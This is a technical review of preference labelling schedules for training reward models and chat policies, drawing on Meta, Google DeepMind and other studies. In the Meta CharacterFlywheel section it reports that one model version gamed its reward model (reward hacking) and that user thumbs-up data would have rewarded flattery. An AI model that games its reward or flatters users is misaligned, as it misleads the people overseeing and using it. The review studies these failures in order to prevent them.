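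Touvron and colleagues explain that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it isn't trained on the latest policy's replies. They therefore collected labels on the latest versions of the model before each new round of tuning. They trained five successive versions by reinforcement learning, about one for every three batches of labels.

As the model improved, labellers judged more and more pairs to be nearly equal, and such pairs are hard for a reward model to learn from. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with the labeller on 80.7% of pairs when the labeller had called one reply significantly better, but on only 54.7% when the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure. Larger batches may have partly made up for the lower value of each label. Accuracy was still rising with more data, which also gave Meta a reason to keep buying labels. Meta did not test whether a constant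 or falling rate of labelling would have worked as well.

The new rounds also caused some forgetting. For the early versions, the researchers had the latest version write several replies to each prompt and trained the next one on the highest-scoring reply. The third version, trained only on replies from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. The researchers then added the best replies from all earlier versions to the training data and report that this solved the problem.

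### Fifteen versions of a chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes rounds of labelling for a product already in public use, Meta's AI characters, which users can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers developed 15 versions of the underlying model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between then and April 2025. They aimed to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the product.

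Each round after the launch had roughly the same steps:

1. The team released a version and gathered conversations from the public and from internal testers.
2. It selected a small, varied sample of these conversations.
3. Labellers judged replies in the sample or chatted with the characters themselves.
4. The team retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far.
5. It trained a new policy, starting again from Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters.
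6. It tested the new policy offline, then on live users for a week.

To select the sample, the team first removed private and unsafe material, then discarded messages that closely resembled others. It also required at least 10% of the sample to be the first exchange of a conversation and limited each character to 3%. Other quotas covered language, region, conversation length and what the user wanted.

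These quotas keep a few popular characters from taking up most of the labels. But they make the sample differ from real traffic, so a fault found in 5% of the sample may be rarer or more common in real conversations.

Labellers compared two replies and picked the more engaging one. They also answered questions about individual replies, such as whether the model had refused a reasonable request or repeated a stock phrase, and they rewrote poor replies. In a separate task, they challenged characters to see whether they would break their instructions. The team left out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long replies or emojis.

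### A reward model one round out of date

Nie and colleagues report the accuracy of four reward models from late 2024. Each was trained on all the labels collected until one week before the release of the next version. The table shows how often each model predicted the labeller's choice on the newest batch in its training data and on the batch that came next. "Finished chats" are existing conversations in which people judged the last reply, and "live chats" are those the labellers held themselves.

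| Labels up to | Finished chats: newest batch | Finished chats: next batch | Live chats: newest batch | Live chats: next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| 18 October | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | – | 66.9% | – |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so after one round the reward models were little better than chance on live chats, and on finished chats they had lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

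A gradual change in the policy does not fully explain the drop. The September reward model scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three batches of finished chats, so its accuracy fell in the first round and then stayed about the same. Each batch may have had its own mix of characters, topics and features. Nie and colleagues do not say how they separated test labels from training labels within a batch. If the two sets were closely related, accuracy on the newest batch would look too high.

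Adding new labels did not harm accuracy on the old ones. The December reward model was right on 74.2% of the finished chats from the September batch, slightly more than the September reward model. Nie and colleagues credit this to changing their labelling guidelines as little as possible, so that labels from different months remained consistent. They did adjust the guidelines after one version of the chat model used too many emojis, so some earlier labels may have rewarded replies that the new guidelines discouraged.

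The researchers also tested whether the conversations used in reinforcement learning had to be recent. They trained the same starting model twice, once on messages sent to the latest version and once on messages sent to earlier ones. When the model was trained on recent messages, active users engaged 10.6% more, and the measure of regular use was 1.6% higher. This test varied the age of the training messages and did not directly measure the effect of the labels' age.

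### Live tests and a failed version

For each live test, the team randomly assigned about 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one. After a week, it compared the two versions on breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. The table also shows how often the reward model rated the new version's replies above the current version's, on messages from the public and from internal testers.

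| Version | Days since previous release | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward model prefers new version (public) | Reward model prefers new version (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | 23 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 19 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | 25 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 31 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
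| 13 | 41 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | 40 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 39 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. Seven improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both, because version 8 lowered breadth and version 12 lowered depth. For versions 10, 11, 13 and 14, the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero on both measures.

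Version 12 was the clearest failure. The reward model strongly preferred version 12's replies on messages from the public, but users engaged less. It preferred the previous version's replies on internal messages. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, a form of reward hacking.

They responded by limiting how much each round could improve the policy according to the reward model, which restricts the optimisation itself, unlike a limit on the number of days. A new version should win less than 65% of comparisons with the previous one, and ideally about 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 65% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.62 and version 12's 70.7% to 0.88, so the limit allows a step about 70% as large as version 12's.

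There is little evidence for that exact number. Version 14 won 68.1% of comparisons on public messages, above the limit, and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 won 66.5% and also did well. A large gap between the public and internal results may be a better warning. The gap was 27 percentage points for version 12, but only 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Only one version failed, so neither rule has been tested much.

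The last three rounds were also the longest, at about 40 days each. Nie and colleagues do not explain why, and so much else changed between versions that their results cannot show whether longer rounds helped or hurt.

### Engagement is not good behaviour

A character can keep people chatting by being helpful or by flattering them. Either could raise breadth or depth, so the live tests are weak evidence that repeated labelling keeps a model's behaviour good.

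Nie and colleagues studied users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, as a source of training data. These reactions are free and arrive constantly, so in principle they could replace many paid labels. But people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night. A reward model trained on these reactions would learn to favour flattery. Partly for this reason and partly because of version 12, the team used the reactions only as an extra score when selecting example replies, and not in reinforcement learning.

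As engagement improved, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, according to an AI judge. Labellers had been marking and rewriting such replies, so reducing them was partly a direct goal. Programming was not a goal, and the score on one programming test fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14.

Even a good reward model may not remove an unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not earn a reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the policy imitating emojis from earlier in the conversation. More labels on emojis would not have prevented the rise, but cleaning up the conversations might have.

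### Keeping old labels or using only new ones

Both Meta teams kept the labels from earlier rounds. In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, training on pooled labels from all rounds worked better than training on only the newest ones, apparently because the reward model then had more data. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million. Each round added simulated labels on replies to 1,000 instructions.

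In the first round, the true score fell sharply and became negative once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at those divergences, whether the reward model had trained on all the labels or only on the newest. Training on all the labels had its clearest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200.

By the fourth round, pooling gave the reward model about 4,000 labels instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance, so extra labels of any age may be especially valuable in this range. A company that collects 100,000 new labels each round probably gains less by keeping the old ones, though old labels still protect against forgetting.

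Pooling also increases the computation needed for each retraining. To reduce this, Wolf and colleagues kept the reward models from all the rounds and averaged their scores. With the small reward models, averaging did no better than using the newest one alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging did almost as well as pooling all the labels by the fourth round.

The gains became small after the third round, so a developer could perhaps collect fewer labels in later rounds. Wolf and colleagues did not test this, because every round had the same number of labels. Some reward hacking remained after the fourth round under every method.

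Labelling could stop once a reward model is "performatively stable", meaning that a policy trained on it produces outputs whose labels would lead to the same reward model again. A theorem shows that repeated retraining quickly reaches such a point if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition. If two kinds of reply have almost the same score, a tiny change in the reward model can reverse their order and lead the policy to switch from one to the other.

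### Reweighting old labels

Instead of buying new labels, a developer can give more weight to the old ones that are most relevant to the current policy. This is the idea behind the off-policy correction proposed by Ackermann and colleagues. For a pair of outputs A and B, the weight is

w = (π_now(A) × π_now(B)) / (π_old(A) × π_old(B))

where π_now and π_old are the probabilities that the current policy and the original policy give to each output. Training multiplies the penalty for each label by w. The formula leaves out the person's choice because, under covariate shift, the right judgement of a pair is the same whichever policy wrote it.

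Suppose that 10% of the original summariser's summaries were fully copied, that 90% of the current one's are, and that nothing else has changed. With 10,000 labelled pairs from the original policy, the weights are as follows.

| Pair | Number of labels | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copied | 100 | 81 | 8,100 |
| One copied | 1,800 | 1 | 1,800 |
| Neither copied | 8,100 | 1/81 | 100 |

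The total weights match the mix of pairs the current policy would produce, but 100 labels now carry 81% of the weight, so a few mistakes among them could do a lot of damage. By a standard formula for weighted samples, (Σw)²/Σw², the 10,000 labels are equivalent to only about 152 equally weighted ones.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with about 278,000 labels, again from a large reward model instead of people. They retrained the smaller reward model with new weights after every 100,000 training samples. The table shows how often the final policy's outputs beat reference answers, according to the large reward model.

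| Task and size of policy (parameters) | No reweighting | Reweighted once | Reweighted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1 billion | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, 1 billion | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

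Only the first row averages several runs. In a longer run with the smallest summariser, four successive reweightings added 8.9, 3.1, 2.7 and 0.5 percentage points, so the gains shrank here too. The method adds only about 19% to the computing time of one full run.

Besides reweighting, Ackermann and colleagues measured the KL penalty from the policy at the last retraining instead of from the original model, which lets the policy move further from the original model over successive rounds. In a separate test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without any reweighting.

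The weights in these experiments were also much closer to 1 than the formula suggests. To stop a few labels from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues limited the ratio to 10, then raised it to the power of 0.001. In the copying example, the weights of 81 and 1/81 would become about 1.002 and 0.996. Real texts can have far more extreme ratios, but no label could count for more than 1.0023 times its normal amount. In practice, the method mostly reduces the influence of outputs that the current policy has become extremely unlikely to write.

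The experiments did not include new labels on the current policy's outputs, so they cannot show how many such labels reweighting would save.

Reweighting also cannot supply a judgement that no one has made. The formula covers every possible output in principle, because a language model gives any text at least a tiny probability, but some outputs are too rare to appear in the labelled set. Suppose the original summariser copied its whole summary once in 10,000 times. Two copied summaries would then appear together in one pair out of 100 million, and a set of 278,000 pairs would almost certainly contain no such pair. If the current policy writes little but copied summaries, someone has to label its new summaries.

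## Google DeepMind, 2026: updating after every 64 labels

Developers who work in rounds may wait weeks for labels on a policy's new outputs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested a much shorter wait, updating both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.

They combined this with a rule for choosing which answers to compare. With both changes, fewer than 20,000 labels worked as well as 200,000 offline ones. However, a program supplied all the labels, and every batch had the same number of labels.

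### A simulated labeller

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models, that had already been trained to imitate example answers. The researchers took 202,000 different prompts from an internal collection, on topics such as writing, coding, maths and science. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for adjusting settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

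For each training prompt, a simulated labeller chose between two answers. The labeller was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human choices. It scored both answers, turned the difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and chose at random according to that probability. If the formula gave one answer a 73% chance, the labeller picked the other 27% of the time. It therefore made mistakes, as people do, but its mistakes followed exactly the formula that the policy's own reward model assumed, which people's mistakes may not do.

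The same labeller judged the results. The win rate is the average probability that it would pick the trained policy's answer over the starting model's. A policy that exploited the labeller's errors would therefore have scored well.

### Four ways to collect the labels

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

- Offline: the starting model writes all the pairs of answers. The researchers fit a reward model to the labels, train the policy on its scores and keep the saved version that does best on the test prompts.
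- Periodic: the researchers repeat these steps after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. The latest policy writes the next set of pairs. The reward model and the policy then start again from their original states and train on all the labels so far. With 200,000 labels, this makes about eight rounds.
- Online: the current policy writes the answers for one batch of 64 prompts. The reward model and the policy both update before the next batch.
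- Information-directed: this works like the online method, but an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty determines which two answers the labeller compares.

The periodic method is a form of batch labelling, and its cost rises steeply as the rounds get shorter. Over eight rounds, the repeated retraining puts about 917,000 labels through the reward model instead of 200,000. Starting again after every 64 labels would raise that to about 313 million. The online method avoids this by adjusting the existing models:

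1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The labeller compares two random answers to each prompt.
3. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 choices.
4. The updated reward model scores the answers. The policy learns from the labelled pair and from the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
5. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts, which get no labels. It learns from the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring answers, then returns to step 1.

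The reward model learns from labels on the policy's current answers before it scores them. It uses each label once, straight away, so it has no store of ageing labels like the one in the Atari experiments. The disadvantage is that it never trains on earlier labels again. Asghari and colleagues do not report whether it forgot any of what it had learned.

The online method generates 2,048 answers for every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels take about 640,000 answers. The offline method generates about 800,000 answers for 200,000 labels, if its policy also trains on 64 prompts at a time. The online method's saving in labels therefore does not seem to come from generating more answers.

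### Why online training collapsed

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online methods improved for some number of batches and then collapsed. Developers could return to a version from before the collapse or make smaller updates to delay it. In the DeepMind experiment, both remedies worked less well than a small change to the training signal.

In the original method, the signal for an answer is p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the labeller prefers it to the other answer. If p is 80%, the better answer gets a signal of +0.3 and the worse one gets −0.3. A positive signal makes an answer more likely and a negative signal makes it less likely. The researchers added a small positive constant, ε, which they call an "affirmative nudge":

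signal = p − ½ + ε

If ε were 0.05, the two signals would become +0.35 and −0.25. With the nudge, training no longer collapsed.

The paper does not establish why the collapse happens. One possibility is that lowering the probability of a bad answer does not determine what replaces it. Some of the lost probability may go to text that the policy has never written in training and the reward model has never scored. Over many updates, this could ruin the policy. The nudge favours answers that the policy already writes, so it would counteract this shift.

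The KL penalty may not stop such a leak. In this experiment it measured the policy's distance from a running average of its own recent versions, so it limited sudden changes more than slow ones. If this explanation is right, a shortage of fresh labels did not cause the collapse, and faster labelling would not have prevented it.

### Choosing the pair that divides the reward model

The information-directed method adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. They share the large network that reads the prompt and the answer, so they increase the total number of parameters by less than 5%. Each member's score is the sum of three parts:

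- the reward model's ordinary score
- the output of a small random network that never changes
- the output of a second small network that trains on the labels

Training adjusts the second network to compensate for the random one on answers like those already labelled, so the members' predictions converge. Their predictions still differ on unfamiliar answers, where the random network continues to have an effect.

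With 16 answers to a prompt, there are 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member predicts the probability that the labeller will prefer one answer to the other. The algorithm then sends the labeller the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.

Choosing pairs by variance is different from choosing near-ties. Suppose that all 100 members give both answers in a pair a 50% chance. The variance is zero because their predictions are identical, and a label would teach them little. If half the members instead give the first answer a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. The variance rule picks this second pair, while a rule that looks for near-ties would treat the two pairs as equally useful.

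In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

The rule can still miss a mistake that all the members share, which is a particular risk here because they use the same large network.

### Ten times fewer labels, and a projection of a thousand

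The information-directed policy reached a win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels that the offline policy needed 200,000 to match. Asghari and colleagues then projected that the saving would grow to 1,000-fold, with a million labels matching a billion offline ones. To do so, they fitted this curve to the win rates of each method, where n is the number of labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The constant a is the number of labels at which the formula gives a 50% win rate, and b determines how quickly the win rate then approaches 100%. The saving, found by setting the two methods' curves equal, grows in proportion to n^(r − 1), where r is the information-directed method's b divided by the offline method's. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, r has to be about 2.2. If r were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be only about 230-fold.

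A billion labels is also 5,000 times as many as the offline method had. In the formula, the offline win rate eventually approaches 100%, but Aouad and colleagues found that the gain from labels on a fixed policy grows only like the square root of a logarithm. If the offline win rate levelled off, the offline method might never match the other one, however many labels it used, and a ratio of their label counts would mean little. The thousandfold saving therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured.

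### Fresh answers or better questions

Part of the saving comes from labelling fresh answers and part from choosing better pairs. The periodic and online methods both have higher win-rate curves than the offline method, and the information-directed method has the highest. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, likewise concludes that periodic and plain online labelling help but do not match the information-directed method.

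The difference between the online and information-directed methods shows fairly cleanly how much choosing pairs helps. The information-directed reward model also had a more complex final stage, but Asghari and colleagues report that adding one did not help the other methods.

The difference between offline and online labelling is harder to interpret because the online policy had the nudge as well as fresh answers, and it learned from the best and worst of 16 answers instead of a random pair. The periodic method is a better test of freshness, since it differs from the offline one mainly in which policy wrote the labelled answers. But its first 25,600 labels were all for the starting model's answers, so it was still identical to offline labelling at 20,000 labels, where the headline comparison takes place. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the tenfold saving a developer could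 get from, say, ten rounds of 2,000 labels.

An older experiment gives a rough idea of how many labels a single refresh can save. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the model to the labels without a separate reward model. They used 10,000 existing labels, then 10,000 new ones on the model's own answers. On a test of difficult user requests, the model scored 14.6 with about a fifth of the labels used by a model that scored 14.9 after training on 100,000 existing labels. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, however, the new labels added nothing. Each new label also took more work than comparing two answers, because an automatic judge picked the best and worst of five.

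The evidence for choosing which pairs to label is mixed. In the Atari and robot experiments, choosing uncertain pairs often did no better than choosing at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Its selection method made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long, with almost no gain in win rate.

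But Oh and colleagues tested a different rule, which chose prompts for which the policy's response was uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. The model's predictions for such pairs are already confident, whereas Asghari and colleagues chose pairs on which the members of their ensemble disagreed. Oh and colleagues also used online DPO, and Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results from any method without a reward model.

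The rule in the Oh experiment had one benefit. When the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to avoid harmful answers, random selection sometimes caused a collapse, and average scores on general tests fell by 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges. With active selection, the scores hardly changed.

Some of the same DeepMind team had found in an earlier experiment that choosing which pairs to label helped. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) updated the reward model but not the language model. Their best rule drew plausible reward functions at random and showed the labeller the answers those functions rated highest. This directs labels towards answers that might be good, while the variance rule selects pairs only for disagreement. The 2026 experiment did not compare the two rules.

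Both rules choose from answers that the policy writes, so a good kind of answer that it writes very rarely may never be labelled. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding the policy for writing answers unlike those in earlier comparisons. The paper reports consistent gains over other online methods.

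### Waiting for people

The simulated labeller answered at once, whereas human labels in OpenAI's 2019 project typically had to come back within 30 minutes. If every batch of 64 took 30 minutes and the policy waited each time, 20,000 labels would take six and a half days and 200,000 would take 65 days.

The developer could instead keep ten batches with the labellers at a time. Each label would then arrive about 640 labels late, a short delay compared with a round of 25,600. Asghari and colleagues did not test delays, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain.

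With human labellers, checking quality would be as hard as in the 2019 project, because careless labels would again reach the reward model before anyone noticed them. An ensemble may make this worse by choosing the most unusual pairs for people to label. The simulated labeller was never careless and applied the same standards throughout.

The prompts came in random order from one fixed collection, so only the policy's answers changed during training. In a public product such as Meta's AI characters, users also bring up new topics.

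### Coverage: an explanation for the value of fresh outputs

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the advantage through coverage, which measures how well the labelled outputs represent those the policy might write. The paper compares DPO on a fixed set of labels with the usual method of training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning.

Suppose the starting model writes answer A half the time, answer B half the time and answer C never, and people find A and B equally good. DPO's loss depends only on how the probability of A changes relative to B, so a policy that writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time fits the labels as well as the starting model does, even if C is terrible. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty applies to the outputs the policy produces during training, so the policy receives a huge penalty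 as soon as it writes C.

Song and colleagues prove a limit on how far each method can fall short of the best policy. Up to a constant, the limit is C times the root-mean-square error on the starting model's outputs, which is the same form as Tang and colleagues' bound. Here, though, C is the largest ratio between an output's probability under a new policy and under the starting model, rather than an average. For DPO, the largest ratio is taken over every possible policy, while for reinforcement learning it is taken only over policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model, so C is never larger than for DPO and may be much smaller. It can still be very large, because a few outputs can become far more likely even when the KL divergence is small.

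In this analysis, "online" means that the policy keeps generating new outputs, which people don't label, while the reward model stays fixed. Song and colleagues also added to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled outputs. For a summariser with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the starting model fell from 69 to 49. Some of the benefit of fresh outputs therefore doesn't depend on labelling them.

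### When other models' answers work better

Fresh labels, collected on a model's latest answers, are not always the best ones for training it. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models by DPO, using either each model's own answers or an existing collection of answers. The same automatic judge labelled both sets. The table shows length-corrected win rates against reference answers.

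| Model | Before training | Trained on existing answers | Trained on own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama 3 gained three times as much from labels on its own answers as from labels on existing ones, Zephyr gained less than half as much, and Phi-2 got worse. With a second round of training, Zephyr reached 33.3% when it used existing answers first and its own second, compared with 23.8% after two rounds on existing answers and about 19% after two rounds on its own.

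Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones. A weak model's own answers may all be poor in similar ways, like recent clips of a robot that cannot yet walk, so a developer could start with existing labels and spend the budget for fresh ones later.

The kind of task also matters. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that a model's own answers work better for maths and coding, while answers from other sources work better for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Mixing the two worked better than using either alone. By contrast, *CroCo* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, which improved its score by at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often lowered it. Training on the model's own answers worked much better, though the other model's answers may have been less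 useful because it was smaller.

### Whether every batch needs 64 labels

Asghari and colleagues collected one label for every prompt from the first batch to the last, so they did not test a declining rate. For each prompt, their algorithm selects for labelling whichever of the 120 pairs the ensemble's members disagree on most, even if they almost agree on all of them. A developer could skip the prompts with little disagreement, as Wu and Sun's algorithm does, so that labelling slows as the ensemble becomes more certain. Asghari and colleagues mention choosing prompts as a direction for future work.

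*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) works out in theory how batch sizes could change. It extends the coverage argument to fresh labels. Each batch moves the policy closer to the best one, so its outputs cover the best policy's outputs better, which makes the next batch more informative.

Let C now measure how poorly the starting policy's outputs cover the best policy's. Let R be the largest possible distance between the two policies, and ε the distance the developer will accept. In the worst case, offline labelling needs on the order of C/ε² labels. With fresh batches, the number is on the order of R²/ε² or C × ln(R/ε), whichever is larger. If C is 1,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 labels offline and about 3,900 with fresh batches. They leave out constants, so they can't predict the saving in a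 real experiment.

A batch that reduces the remaining distance r by a fixed proportion needs a number of labels proportional to C(r)/r², where C(r) is the worst coverage at that distance. The table uses Kim and colleagues' simplest upper bound for C(r), e^(2r).

| Distance from the best policy | Labels needed, relative to distance 1 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 119 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 17 |

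Early batches have to be large because the policy seldom writes informative outputs. They can then shrink quickly. Near the end, coverage is good, but the remaining differences are small and take many labels to measure. Kim and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee for a schedule in which each batch is a fixed fraction of the one before, followed by one large final batch.

OpenAI's 2019 schedule, which fell to zero, had no such final batch. A developer who accepts a larger error ε can make the final batch smaller, since its size grows with 1/ε². The proof assumes a simple type of policy that can match people's preferences exactly, and each update uses only the newest batch. Reusing the earlier labels might reduce the number needed at the end.

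## Letting AI label most outputs and people the rest

Developers can also use fewer human labels by having an AI model label most outputs and asking people only about those it probably gets wrong. AI labels are much cheaper. In a budgeting example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a human label costs 50 cents and an AI label guided by human examples costs 5 cents.

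Once an output has an AI label, a human label matters only if it is different. If the AI labeller is right three times out of four, three quarters of human labels on randomly chosen outputs will just confirm its answer. The reduction in human labelling therefore depends on predicting which AI labels are wrong.

### Finding labels that break the pattern

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for AI labels that conflict with the AI's other labels. They used two existing collections, with 161,000 comparisons of chat replies and 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Their method works in rounds:

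1. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o, labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. The gap for each pair is the score of the output that the label favours minus the score of the other one.
3. People label pairs with moderately negative gaps, where the reward model's scores contradict the AI label. If a gap is very negative, the method reverses the AI label without asking anyone.
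4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on AI labels with large positive gaps. It leaves out many of the AI labels in between. The process then returns to step 2, with the new reward model scoring the pairs.

The method sets its cut-off points where the curve of sorted gaps bends. If the curve bends at a gap of +2, the method reverses labels with gaps below −2, and people start labelling at −2 and work upwards.

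The rounds used a random quarter of each collection. People labelled 4% of that quarter in each round, or 1% of the whole collection, until the human share reached 6% for chat and 7% for summaries. The final reward model then labelled everything.

Each round used the same number of human labels, but their benefit shrank. The table shows the reward model's accuracy in a test that started with labels from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini.

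| Round | Chat, with human labels | Chat, without | Summaries, with human labels | Summaries, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 79.9% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 82.7% | 74.8% | 80.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 84.7% | 73.5% | 82.5% | 74.9% |
| 4 | 87.6% | 74.8% | 83.3% | 75.4% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 75.7% | 83.7% | 75.2% |

The first round of human labels added 4.9 and 3.4 percentage points, and the fifth added 0.1 and 0.4. Later rounds could perhaps have been smaller, but Xu and colleagues did not test a declining schedule. They found that spreading the labels over several rounds worked up to 4.2 points better than collecting them all at once. Using more, smaller batches made no clear difference, so they recommend about two.

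The researchers compared the method with full human labelling by using DPO to train language models on each set of labels. Another AI model judged how often these models' answers beat those of a model trained only on example answers.

| Labels used | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with 6–7% replaced by human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
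| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than full human labelling, but the human labels in that comparison had been filtered. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that its scores contradicted, which was 25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels. They did this to remove careless mistakes, and the filtered labels did produce better models. Models trained on the original labels reached only 51.0% and 59.4%. But RLTHF also used the filtered labels in place of people's corrections, and real labellers would probably correct the AI less consistently.

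The comparison with random choice also measures more than the effect of the selection rule. Per human label, RLTHF raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as random choice for chat and 5.3 times as much for summaries. GPT-4o was wrong on about 25% of chat pairs and 21% of summary pairs, so a perfect selection rule would correct only four to five times as many mistakes per label as random choice. RLTHF also repeated the human labels and left out doubtful AI ones, while the random version kept all the remaining AI labels. Without those two steps, RLTHF's accuracy after five rounds was only 75.8% for chat and 76.0% for summaries.

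### Eight rounds with people, then none

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used human labels mainly to test and guide AI labellers. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. People verified some of the pairs, with help from search engines and AI models, and a reward model trained on AI-labelled pairs took a test on the human-verified ones. For each test pair, the system then looked for similar unverified pairs. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice, the number of similar pairs was

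8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

The system therefore added eight pairs for each mistake, four for each correct choice at 60% and one for each correct choice at 90%. Several AI models labelled the new pairs after seeing up to eight similar examples that people had verified.

Where the AI labels went thus depended on the reward model's mistakes. People prioritised pairs with a fairly clear answer and discarded any they could not decide, so human effort did not go to the most disputed cases.

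In the second stage, people did no labelling. The system kept an existing label if the best reward model gave it a probability above 50%, and AI models judged the rest. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a further check. About 26 million pairs remained.

The human share therefore fell from at most about half in the first stage to zero in the second. Liu and colleagues say that people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or about 1% of the collection. But they also report a pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for roughly nine months, which suggests a total of only about 80,000 to 120,000.

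Each human-verified pair cost $0.10 to $0.70, so the total at that pace would be about $8,000 to $82,000. Some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, so the same work would cost more elsewhere.

In an early version with 16 million pairs, a reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.8% of the pairs, about 290,000, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, on average over six benchmarks. The 1.8% is a share of all the curated pairs, including AI-labelled ones, so it is not the share labelled by people.

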